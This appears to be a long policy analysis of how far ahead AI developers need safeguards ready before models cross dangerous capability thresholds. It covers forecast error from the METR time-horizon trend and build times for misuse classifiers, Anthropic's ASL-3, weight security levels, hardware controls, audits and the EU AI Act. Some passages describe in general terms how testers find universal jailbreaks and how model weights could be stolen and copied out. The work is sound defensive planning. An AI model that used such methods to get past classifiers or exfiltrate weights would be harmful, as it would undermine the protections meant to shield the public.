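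If a late month costs $5.6 billion and a month of early readiness costs $50 million (an invented number), the newsvendor rule says to aim for a 5.6 ÷ 5.65, or 99%, chance of being on time. If the developer would restrict access until the safeguard was ready, and so cut exposure to 1.5% of its unrestricted level, a late month would cost about $83 million and the target would fall to 62%. A planner therefore has to decide what the developer will do with an unprotected model before choosing a target, and a promise to restrict access justifies the lower target only if the developer will keep it.

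These inputs are rough. Anterola and colleagues chose many of them by judgment, and the 90% range around the $500 billion estimate runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, the optimal chance of having safeguards ready on time rises from 96% to 99.6%. They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons. They also suggest a minimum cyber threshold that does not depend on the dollar estimates. A model crosses it when tests show that it can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network at least some of the time. A shared threshold would let forecasters at different companies predict the same event.

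Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend building a margin into the threshold. A developer might set it halfway to human expert level, or act when the increase in risk is "substantial" instead of waiting until it is "severe". They also suggest comparing the upper end of a test's confidence interval with the threshold, so that an uncertain result counts as a possible crossing. If safeguards are late, a lower threshold makes the first weeks of the gap less dangerous, because the model has not yet reached the level that could cause the worst harm. The model will also reach a lower threshold sooner, so a planner who lowers it has to forecast the date again and re-estimate the harm from each month that safeguards are late.

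### How long the gap lasts

Two plans can have the same chance of being late but leave people exposed for very different lengths of time. In the running example, the arrival time has a standard deviation of 6 months. A second threshold, 48 months away with the same 25% relative error, has a standard deviation of 12 months. If we treat the build time as certain for now and errors follow a bell curve, the lead time for a 5% chance of being late is 1.645 standard deviations, or 9.9 months for the first plan and 19.7 for the second.

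The expected time unprotected averages over every outcome, counting zero whenever the safeguard is on time:

expected months unprotected = σ × [φ(*z*) − *z* × chance of being late]

Here σ is the standard deviation, *z* is the lead time divided by σ, and φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*. For the first plan, the formula gives 6 × (0.1031 − 1.645 × 0.05), or 0.125 months, which is about 4 days. For the second, it gives 0.25 months, or about 8 days. When the plans are late, the average delay is 2.5 months for the first and 5 months for the second.

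A planner can use these figures to check whether a lead time meets a risk threshold. Suppose each unprotected month brings a 1% chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. The first plan carries a risk of 0.125%, or 1 in 800. That is over 12 times the loosest limit Anderson-Samways and colleagues found in other industries, if the developer treats the yearly limit as the total risk allowed for this one crossing. To meet the limit, the developer has to cut the expected time unprotected to 0.01 months, about 7 hours. This requires a lead time of 15.4 months, which leaves a 0.5% chance of being late. The running example's lead time is only 12 months, so its developer would also need other measures, such as a cap on monthly risk or slower development.

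The newsvendor rule gives both plans the same target because it assumes every unprotected month does equal harm. But some harm happens all at once. If thieves copy a model's weights on the first day of a gap, closing the gap a month later doesn't undo the theft. Suppose being late, by however long, is as bad as adding 100 months of lead time. The best target is then a 97.4% chance of being on time for the first plan and 93.9% for the second. The second target is lower because that plan's outcomes are more spread out, so each extra month of lead time reduces the chance of being late by less. JCSS similarly recommends lower targets where loads or strengths vary by more than 40%, since high reliability would cost too much.

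Harm can also accelerate as attackers learn what a model can do and share their methods. A five-month gap is then more than five times as bad as a one-month gap, and the plan with the wider spread needs a higher target.

### The costs of being early

Large margins are expensive even when the rule recommends them. At a ratio of 19 to 1, the first plan's safeguard waits 10 months on average, and the waiting accounts for about four fifths of the plan's expected cost. Raising the chance of being on time from 95% to 99% adds another 4.1 months of lead time and avoids about 3 days of expected exposure, so each day of exposure avoided costs about 38 days of waiting:

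| Chance of being on time | Cost ratio that justifies it | Lead time (months) | Expected time unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 73 days |
| 90% | 9 | 7.7 | 9 days |
| 95% | 19 | 9.9 | 4 days |
| 99% | 99 | 14.0 | 15 hours |
| 99.9% | 999 | 18.5 | 1 hour |

Preparing safeguards early ties up staff and computing power, and it can also make models less useful if the safeguards are switched on early. A filter that blocks dangerous biology questions will also block some legitimate research, so switching it on a year early would deny researchers that help for a year with little gain in safety. A developer can avoid this by testing the filter, keeping it ready and switching it on when a model approaches the threshold. Late safeguards can also delay benefits if the developer holds back a useful model until they are finished.

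A safeguard can also be finished before anyone understands the threat. A team might design a filter for people who ask a chatbot for instructions, and the dangerous capability might then arrive in an agent that works alone for days. Koessler and colleagues argue that one advantage of risk thresholds is that regulators can limit harm without locking in premature safety measures. This is a good argument against committing to a design early, but a weaker one against starting early, because a team that finds the flaw ten months before the capability arrives still has time to rebuild, unlike one that finishes just in time. The chance of a rebuild does raise the cost of being ready early. If it doubles the cost of each early month, the ratio in the running example falls from 19 to 9.5, and the best lead time falls by two months.

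Some regulators deliberately require more caution than the newsvendor rule. Under the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", companies typically have to keep reducing risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If that means paying up to ten times the value of the harm avoided, a ratio of 19 between the cost of being late and the cost of being early becomes 190, and the target chance of being ready on time rises from 95% to 99.5%. Critics call the principle vague and say it encourages excessive caution and holds back innovation.

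*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* raises the more basic objection that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to quantify. It points to robust decision making, a method from climate planning in which analysts test each option against many plausible futures. A planner could do this by calculating the lead time for a range of cost ratios. In the table, raising the ratio from 99 to 999 adds 4.5 months to the lead time, so a planner who knows the ratio only to within a factor of ten can still narrow down the lead time.

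## Measuring the forecast error that remains

A planner can use a target, such as a 5% chance of being late, to work out how many standard deviations of margin to allow. To convert that margin into months, the planner also needs the standard deviation of the forecast error. The running example uses an assumed value, 25% of the wait, but a real planner has to estimate it from past forecasts whose outcomes are now known.

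### Scoring past forecasts

The team starts by listing its past forecasts of when models would cross defined thresholds. For each one it needs the median wait it predicted and the wait that followed, both counted from the day it made the forecast. It then calculates

log ratio = ln(actual wait ÷ predicted wait)

Using a ratio makes forecasts of different lengths comparable, since a three-month miss is serious on a six-month forecast and minor on a four-year one. Taking the logarithm gives early and late misses by the same factor scores of equal size. A capability that arrives in half the predicted time scores −0.69, and one that takes twice as long as predicted scores +0.69.

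The average log ratio is the team's bias. The team subtracts it from every score, and the standard deviation of what is left is the residual error. Here is an invented record of five forecasts:

| Predicted wait (months) | Actual wait (months) | Log ratio | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | +0.05 | +0.25 |
| 26 | 15 | −0.55 | −0.35 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.00 | +0.20 |
| 17 | 12 | −0.35 | −0.15 |
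| 36 | 31 | −0.15 | +0.05 |

The average is −0.20, so models typically needed e^−0.20, or 82%, of the predicted time. The team multiplies its next forecast by 0.82, which turns a raw forecast of 29 months into 24. The squares of the values in the last column add up to 0.25. Dividing this sum by 4 (one less than the number of cases, because the average came from the same data) and taking the square root gives a log standard deviation of 0.25, the figure in the running example.

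A record of crossed thresholds leaves out forecasts that are still open. Suppose the team predicted a 12-month wait and 30 months have passed without a crossing. That forecast has already missed badly, but it has no log ratio yet, and ignoring it exaggerates how often capabilities arrive early. The team can enter it as "at least ln(30 ÷ 12)" and use a statistical method that accepts lower bounds. If one new model crosses three thresholds at once, the team should count the three misses as little more than one case, because they have largely the same cause.

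### The penalty for a short record

If the record is long and the errors follow a bell curve, a margin of 1.645 standard deviations leaves a 5% chance of being late. Five cases are too few to use that multiplier, because the spread and the bias correction are both estimates.

Statisticians account for uncertainty in the spread by replacing the bell curve with Student's *t*, a similar curve with more probability in its tails. For five cases, this raises the multiplier for the 5% point from 1.645 to 2.132. Uncertainty in the bias correction adds a fifth of the original variance, so the multiplier is also multiplied by √(1 + 1/5). The new multiplier is 2.132 × √1.2 = 2.34, which is 42% above the original 1.645.

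| Past cases | Multiplier for a 5% chance | Month before which arrival has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.73 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3.37 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 2.34 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 1.92 | 14.8 |
| 30 | 1.73 | 15.6 |
| Unlimited | 1.645 | 15.9 |

The last column uses the running example's 24-month median and a measured spread of 0.25. A team with only five cases has to plan for an arrival two and a half months earlier than a team that knows its spread exactly. The first few additional cases help most, since going from three cases to five moves the planned arrival about three months later, while going from ten to thirty moves it less than one month later.

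A short record makes the planning date earlier, and the shift is larger for stricter targets. For a 1% chance, the planning date is month 13.4 with unlimited cases and month 8.6 with five.

### What other technologies show

AI developers will not have thirty comparable thresholds to score for some time, so fields with longer records are worth examining. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested cost forecasts for 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and Japanese beer. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock.

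Farmer and Lafond tested their forecasts by hindcasting. Starting from a past date, they estimated the trend from the five most recent yearly changes, forecast the cost in every later year for which they had data, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This produced 6,391 forecasts reaching up to 20 years ahead. Hindcasting is a stricter test than checking how closely a curve fits the data used to draw it. They note that several earlier studies had found error bars based on closeness of fit to be too narrow.

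If *m* is the number of past yearly changes and τ the number of years ahead, their formula for the average squared error is

mean squared error = (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*)

in units of the technology's estimated yearly variance, which is the square of its volatility (the standard deviation of the yearly shocks).

The τ inside the brackets comes from accumulated shocks, since each year adds an independent shock and their variances add up. The τ²/*m* comes from error in the estimated trend. An average of *m* yearly changes has 1/*m* times the variance of a single change, and a forecaster who gets the yearly trend wrong repeats the error τ times, which multiplies its variance by τ². The fraction in front accounts for having to estimate the volatility, as Student's *t* did above. Forecasting one year ahead from five past changes gives the same 2.132 × √1.2, because both problems involve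 predicting one new value from five old ones.

| Years ahead (τ) | Accumulated shocks (τ) | Error in the trend (τ²/5) | Typical error, in units of volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 14.1 |

The two sources of error are equal when τ equals *m*. When τ is greater than *m*, the forecast extends further ahead than the record reaches back, and most of the error comes from the estimated slope of the trend.

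Collecting data more often does not improve the estimate of the trend. Five years of quarterly figures provide 20 changes instead of five, but a two-year forecast is then eight steps ahead instead of two, and each step has a quarter of the variance. The sum is (8 + 64/20) ÷ 4 = 2.8, the same as the 2 + 0.8 in the table. Quarterly data do give a better estimate of the volatility, which reduces the fraction in front from 2 to 1.12. Improving the estimate of the trend requires a longer history over which the trend has stayed the same.

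After scaling the errors this way, Farmer and Lafond could fit technologies as different as memory chips and chemicals to one distribution. They had to adjust for the tendency of one shock to be followed by another in the same direction, which made errors larger than the simple formula predicts. They also looked for heavy tails, meaning more extreme misses than the distribution allows, and found little evidence of them. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

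These results slightly overstate how accurate the forecasts would have been. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen at a statistically significant rate, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. This omission is fairly harmless for safeguards, because a capability arrives later if its trend stalls. The number of independent cases is also much smaller than 6,391. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, point out that hindcast errors within one technology are not independent. They checked their own results for 51 products and technologies by running the same procedure on many simulated datasets.

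### From capability error to date error

Farmer and Lafond forecast a level at a given date, whereas a safeguard planner needs the date of a given level. On a logarithmic scale the conversion is a division:

date error = error in log capability ÷ yearly growth in log capability

Suppose a model can do one-hour tasks, the threshold is 64-hour tasks, and the doubling time is four months. The model will reach the threshold after six doublings, or 24 months. If it can actually do two-hour tasks, the threshold is one doubling closer and the capability arrives four months early. If the starting level is right but the true doubling time is three months, the wait is 18 months and the capability arrives six months early. An error in the starting level shifts the arrival date by the same number of months however far away the threshold is, while an error in the doubling time shifts it more the longer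 the wait.

In Farmer and Lafond's data, faster progress hardly reduces the error in a forecast date, even though the error is divided by the rate of progress, because technologies that improved faster were also more volatile, nearly in proportion. Transistor costs fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.50 a year (about 39%) with a volatility of 0.24. If that volatility is known, a two-year forecast from five years of data has a spread of 0.24 × √2.8 = 0.40. Dividing by 0.50 gives 0.80 years, which is nearly 10 months, or 40% of the two-year wait. For DRAM memory chips, the same calculation gives 17 months, or about 70%.

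By this standard the running example's 25% looks optimistic. The comparison is loose, though, because AI capability is growing much faster than anything in the sample. The cost of DNA sequencing, which improved fastest, fell by a factor of 2.3 a year, while the best-known measure of AI progress has recently been growing about tenfold a year.

### The METR trend and its first large miss

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with 50% success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays human specialists to attempt most of them while being timed. It then fits a curve of each model's success rate against the human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures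 the difficulty of the work, not the model's working time, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) put the best models' time horizon at about one hour, doubling roughly every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Going from one hour to 27 takes about 4.75 doublings. At seven months each, that would have taken about 33 months, until December 2027, but it took about 20.

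The log ratio is ln(20 ÷ 33), or about −0.5. If forecasts from this trend were unbiased and had a spread of 0.25, a miss this early would happen about once in 50 forecasts, so the forecasts are probably biased, more widely spread, or both.

Before using the forecast error, a planner should check that the starting point and end point of the comparison measure the same thing. Their dates are fairly comparable. METR takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and skips some models, and developers have a model before the public does. But these delays affect both points, so they partly cancel.

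The tasks changed more. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its estimates, and in May it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The one-hour and 27-hour readings therefore come from different tests.

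If the new test gives results twice as high as the old one would have, the comparable figure is 13.5 hours, the old trend implies 26 months to reach it, and the log ratio shrinks to −0.27. The new test's results would have to be almost four times too high to remove the miss entirely. The change of tasks makes the size of the miss uncertain, but models very probably did improve faster than the seven-month trend.

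It is much less clear how a planner should respond to the miss, because one miss is not enough to distinguish bias from spread. The method may consistently predict waits about two thirds too long, or it may be right on average but vary widely from one forecast to the next. A single log ratio of −0.5 is consistent with both explanations, and the sample standard deviation of one number is undefined.

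The two readings lead to different forecasts. If the whole miss is bias, a 24-month forecast becomes 14.4 months, and with a spread of 0.25 around the new date, the capability has a 5% chance of arriving before month 9.5. If the whole miss is scatter, the median stays at 24 months but the spread doubles to about 0.5, which puts the 5% date at roughly month 10.5. Either way, a 12-month build that starts today would fail the running example's target even if it finished on schedule. The ambiguity matters more to someone who needs the median, for example to judge how long a finished safeguard is likely to sit unused before the capability arrives.

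### Which stretch of history to use

Some of the forecast error came from the choice of data. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Applied to the same 4.75 doublings, these rates give waits of 33, 29 and 21 months, and the last would have been almost exactly right.

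The latest stretch of data is not always the best basis for a forecast. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula, with a constant trend and a known volatility, a forecast 33 months ahead has an error about 1.6 times as large if it rests on one year of data instead of six. A forecaster who relies on a short record can detect a real acceleration quickly, but can also mistake a lucky year for an acceleration.

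Greenblatt's figures and the latest METR estimate allow a crude hindcast. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or 110 days. If a forecaster had used each figure to predict the next, the log ratios would have been −0.13, −0.32 and −0.20. All three are negative, which points to bias, although three misses in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four. Their average is −0.22, and their residual spread is only 0.09. That spread is far too small to rely on because the periods overlap, the tests differ, and there are only three cases, which raises the multiplier to 3.37. Applying the procedure anyway gives a corrected median of 19 months for a 24-month forecast, and a 5% chance of arrival before month 14.

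Correcting for past acceleration also assumes that it will continue. Some of it probably came from developers devoting more of their computing power to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and earns rewards for solving them. That share cannot keep rising forever, so the acceleration could fade. It could also increase if AI speeds up AI research. A planner who applies the correction should widen the spread to allow for both possibilities.

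### Disputes about the measurement

Critics of the trend mostly object to the horizons themselves, and their objections have quite different consequences for a forecast date.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. The standard analysis assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a person makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates predicted success on held-out data better than METR's method did.

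Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but some doublings may be harder to achieve than others. If the relationship bends again above 30 hours, a constant doubling time will give the wrong date for a threshold beyond the bend, and nobody could predict that from the old record. They recommend checking the relationship's shape whenever a test adds longer tasks.

The human times are rough too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), tests how this uncertainty affects the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) also reports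 that its choice of tasks often leaves horizons uncertain by a factor of 2 in both directions.

A 10% error in the doubling time shifts a 24-month forecast by 2.4 months. An error of a factor of 2.3 in every reading is 1.2 doublings, which is 4.3 months of progress at the latest rate and 8.4 months at the old one. That error matters when the threshold describes something in the world, such as an attack that would take a skilled team two weeks. If developers instead define the threshold as a score on the same test, the error leaves the crossing date unchanged. The one bias ErnestScribbler could not test is more troublesome because it could change the doubling time itself. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are.

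Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations of the trend greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He compares METR-style horizons, taken from extrapolations based on an index of many benchmarks, with figures from OpenAI and Google on AI use inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. At 3.6 months per doubling, a gap that size would put real-world ability 18 or 19 months behind the extrapolated horizons. Naam finds that the gap is growing, so if planners corrected their forecasts by a fixed amount, the correction would soon be out of date.

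METR's own results support part of this. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gap probably matters more for some thresholds than others. Research involves judgment about what is worth trying, and success can take months to recognise. An intruder usually knows at once whether a break-in worked, which makes hacking more like METR's checkable tasks. Data about research work inside AI companies are therefore a weak reason to add 18 months to a forecast of dangerous cyber capability.

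### Forecasters' own error bars

Forecasters' published ranges provide another estimate of the remaining error. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) looked back in March at a prediction she had made on January 14, when the longest horizon was about five hours. She had expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

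That range implies a standard deviation of 0.58 on a logarithmic scale, or 0.84 doublings. Her median implied a doubling every 5.1 months, so the date error is about 4.3 months, or 37% of the 11.5 months forecast. This is close to the figure for transistors.

By March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative because a new model had already reached an estimated 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval on that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings. At the rate of progress she expected, those doublings would take more than a year and a half, so the measurement alone left that much uncertainty about where models stood. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours, only slightly above her January median, but they used harder tasks, and the old ones might have given a higher number.

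Cotra's January forecast implied that models would reach 27 hours in about 12.4 months. They took about 10.2, so the forecast's log ratio, scored by date, is −0.20. This score and the −0.5 from March 2025 are not independent cases, because the same November 2026 reading settled both forecasts. Any error in that reading affects both scores.

With so little evidence from AI itself, a planner who has no record of past forecasts could reasonably use a spread of about 40%, borrowed from other fields. In the running example, this moves the date by which the capability has a 5% chance of arriving from month 15.9 to month 12.4, which leaves almost no room for a 12-month build to overrun.

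Developers can build a better record than this fairly quickly. Companies that sign the European Commission's code already have to estimate when their models will exceed the highest risk tier reached so far. If they also forecast nearer events, such as when a model will first pass a particular cyberattack test, they could score several forecasts a year, though they would need to rescale the errors before applying them to longer waits. With five years of data, Farmer and Lafond's formula converts a spread of 44% on six-month forecasts to 25% on 24-month ones, because independent shocks partly cancel over a longer wait.

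## How long different safeguards take to build

The running example assumes that the safeguard takes 12 months to build. Real build times range from days for an update to an existing filter to more than seven years for parts of a major law, and for some research nobody can say how long it will take. Build time runs from the decision to start until the readiness date. Developers usually announce when a safeguard is ready but seldom when they decided to start, so most of the durations below are estimates from public milestones.

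### Misuse classifiers and monitoring

A misuse classifier is an AI model that reads people's requests to a larger model and the larger model's answers, and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company built its own. Staff defined which uses to prohibit, which are close to the threat but might be acceptable, and which are plainly fine. They generated artificial conversations of each kind and trained language models to tell them apart. They also added slower monitoring that checks conversations afterwards, a bounty for people who find ways past the defenses, and a vetting process that exempts trusted organizations from some of the blocking.

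All of this is engineering with known steps, and testing probably determines how long it takes. Testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of writing requests that reliably get past all of a model's protections. Each time they find one, the team has to retrain the classifier and test it again. The team also has to make the classifier block fewer harmless requests and use less computing power before customers will tolerate it.

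Repairing a classifier is much faster than building the first one. When someone finds a new jailbreak, Anthropic aims to strengthen its classifiers within "days to weeks" by having a language model write many variations of the attack and training the classifiers on them. A team that already runs one classifier can therefore plan on a shorter build for the next, as long as the new threat also shows up in conversations. For example, Anthropic's first version covered only biological weapons, and extending it to chemical weapons is a smaller job than catching an agent that spreads a cyberattack over thousands of steps that look harmless.

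Very few safeguard projects have public start, target and finish dates. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives all three for "world-class internal red-teaming" (having staff attack the company's own safeguards to find weaknesses). The company set this goal on February 19, 2026, with a target of January 1, 2027, and completed it on October 6, 2026, taking 7.5 months instead of the planned 10.4. This is weak evidence that such projects finish early, because Anthropic both chose the goal and judged when it was complete.

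### The ASL-3 safeguards

The best-documented example is Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, which combines these classifiers with security to prevent theft of a model's weights. Anthropic's policy required both for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on September 19, 2023, Anthropic (2023) wrote that it was "currently preparing" safeguards that it expected might become binding "in the next year or two". When Anthropic published its plans on October 15, 2024, many of the security measures were in place, but staff were still building the classifiers and the monitoring.

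In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In its tests, the model fell below the threshold for ASL-3 safeguards but showed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic then decided to give its next top model those safeguards whether or not it had established that the model needed them. It activated them on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

That makes 20 months from the first public mention to activation. The time needed to build the safeguards could be longer, because work had already begun by September 2023, or shorter, because nobody had to hurry while models were far from the threshold. Anthropic activated the safeguards seven months after publishing its plans and no more than three months after deciding to cover the next model. A developer starting from nothing would probably need longer than either of those periods, because Anthropic had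 already done much of the work when it published the plans.

Anthropic activated the safeguards without having established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to these weapons, and some outside testers reported that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Settling the question would have taken time because, according to Anthropic, testing takes longer the closer a model gets to a threshold. Waiting would have meant either delaying the release or releasing a possibly dangerous model without the safeguards.

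Anthropic had given two further reasons before it released Opus 4. It wanted the safeguards ready before they became necessary, and it expected to find faults that only practice would reveal. The company could also easily switch the safeguards off if later tests showed that the model didn't need them. The main drawbacks of using them were some extra computing and some blocked requests from legitimate users.

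A developer that follows this rule needs its safeguards ready by the date when tests can no longer rule out a crossing. If tests in the running example become inconclusive three months before the capability arrives, the developer needs the safeguard by month 21 instead of month 24. Starting a 12-month build today then leaves 9 months of lead time instead of 12.

The safeguards were also less complete at activation than the date implies. Anthropic described its limits on data leaving secure systems as preliminary, and eight days before activation it had narrowed the security standard so that it covered fewer kinds of insider. A planner who uses the 20-month figure should check that "finished" means something similar for the new project.

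### Security for model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without any classifier. RAND (2024), a US research organization, interviewed security experts and defined five security levels, each named for the attackers it should stop:

| Level | Attackers a system can probably stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
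| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on data output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

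RAND lists eight urgent measures, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, and judges most of them feasible within about a year if a company makes them a priority. It gives five years as an example of how long measures that would stop the most capable states might take. It does not estimate a build time for each level.

The one-year estimate describes what a determined company could do, and actual progress looks slower. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), published more than a year after RAND's report, no company met SL3. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 two months before that paper was published, but this doesn't contradict the finding, because SL3 includes insider threats. ASL-3 covers criminal groups but not insiders who can access the systems that process the weights.

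Most of the work up to SL3 is applying familiar controls everywhere in the company, since an attacker needs only one unprotected copy of the weights. Anthropic added more than 100 controls for ASL-3 and had 5.2% of its employees in security and related roles. One of the less familiar controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model occupies two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte per second, copying it out takes 23 days, which gives defenders time to notice. To set a limit that low, the company first has to find and reduce every legitimate flow of data out of those systems, which takes time although no single step is difficult.

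SL5 is slow to reach because of the buildings, chips and people it requires. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements from a task force founded in March 2025 to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. The requirements are designed to counter attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on work that companies cannot speed up later, such as building shielded facilities and getting security features into future chips. Once that work is done, the task force wants a company to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

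The plan therefore splits the build time into several years of preparation and a six-month activation. The preparation commits a company to much less than full SL5 does. Full SL5 would disrupt the company's research by cutting its systems off from outside networks. A company that skips the preparation cannot make up those years when a dangerous capability appears.

Some of the delay is outside any company's control. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private employers can vet staff thoroughly enough without government help, which might require new legal authority. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a US government program of two to three years to develop the missing tools, followed by full-scale data centers costing tens of billions of dollars. RAND's benchmark also restricts SL5 software to what a company writes itself or gets from an extremely reliable source.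 *Implications of the AI security gap* guesses that a list of all the software that researchers use at one leading AI company would be longer than the article.

The evidence for these durations is thin. *The AI Security Landscape* (Nevo, 2025), a talk with the RAND report's co-author Dan Lahav, describes the speakers' analysis of the effort needed to reach SL3, SL4 or SL5 as preliminary. The task force's target of 2028 or 2029 agrees with RAND's five years, but the task force built on RAND's work, so its target is not an independent check. RAND's experts also disagreed about what to build. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states, in which case SL5 could not be reached in any amount of time.

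### Controls built into hardware

Security features in AI chips can protect a model's weights even from someone who controls the computer around them. In confidential computing, for example, the weights stay encrypted until they reach a protected part of the processor. Governments might also want chips that report their location or that auditors can check for tampering.

New chip features take a long time to introduce because they have to be included in the design before manufacturing begins. The designer then has to produce the chip, customers have to buy it, and data centers have to replace enough of their old ones. Thiergart and colleagues say that these features take years to develop and that AI companies have to approach chipmakers while the architecture can still be changed. A company that approaches them too late has to wait for the next generation of chips.

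Nvidia announced its H100, the first GPU with confidential computing, in March 2022. In mid-2024, RAND still considered the technique too immature to protect model weights in production. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, still relied on the main processor for some protections, and that makers of commercial chips do not design them to resist physical attack. Including design time, two to five years is a reasonable guess for developing a new hardware control. A feature that needs only new software on existing chips could arrive much sooner, but would usually be easier to defeat.

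### Outside evaluators and audits

Outside evaluation requires skilled people, access to the model, and agreement on what the evaluators may test and publish. A single round of tests can take weeks, but building an organization that can run it takes longer. The UK government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and published its first test results in May 2024, 13 months after the announcement. The institute had generous funding and strong political support, so a new body elsewhere might well take longer.

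Audits often take a minimum amount of time, regardless of budget. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, a common type of security report, auditors check that controls worked over a period that usually lasts three months to a year. Auditors can review the design of controls much earlier, as they did for Anthropic's planned ASL-3 controls, and their suggestions are easiest to adopt at that stage.

Rushing the tests makes them less informative. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushing them. Anthropic (2026) has since proposed that governments require developers of the most capable models to use external evaluators. Such a law would help only if enough qualified evaluators existed when it took effect, so the plan should also allow time to train them.

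### Legislation

The European Union's AI Act shows how long a large law can take:

| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the law | 0 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach political agreement | 32 |
| August 2024 | The law enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses apply | 45 |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models apply | 51 |
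| August 2026 | Original date for most rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring | 63 |
| December 2027 | Latest date for those rules under a postponement the Commission proposed in November 2025 | 79 |

For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, the same proposal moved the latest date from August 2027 to August 2028, 87 months after the start. The Commission wanted the delay because the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late. Passing the law took 39 of the 87 months, so more than half of the wait came afterwards.

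The rules for general-purpose models, which matter most for dangerous capabilities, were not in the 2021 proposal. Legislators added them during the negotiations, and they began to apply 32 months after the release of ChatGPT. The Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until a year later, in August 2026. The rules might have taken much longer if a suitable bill had not already been in progress.

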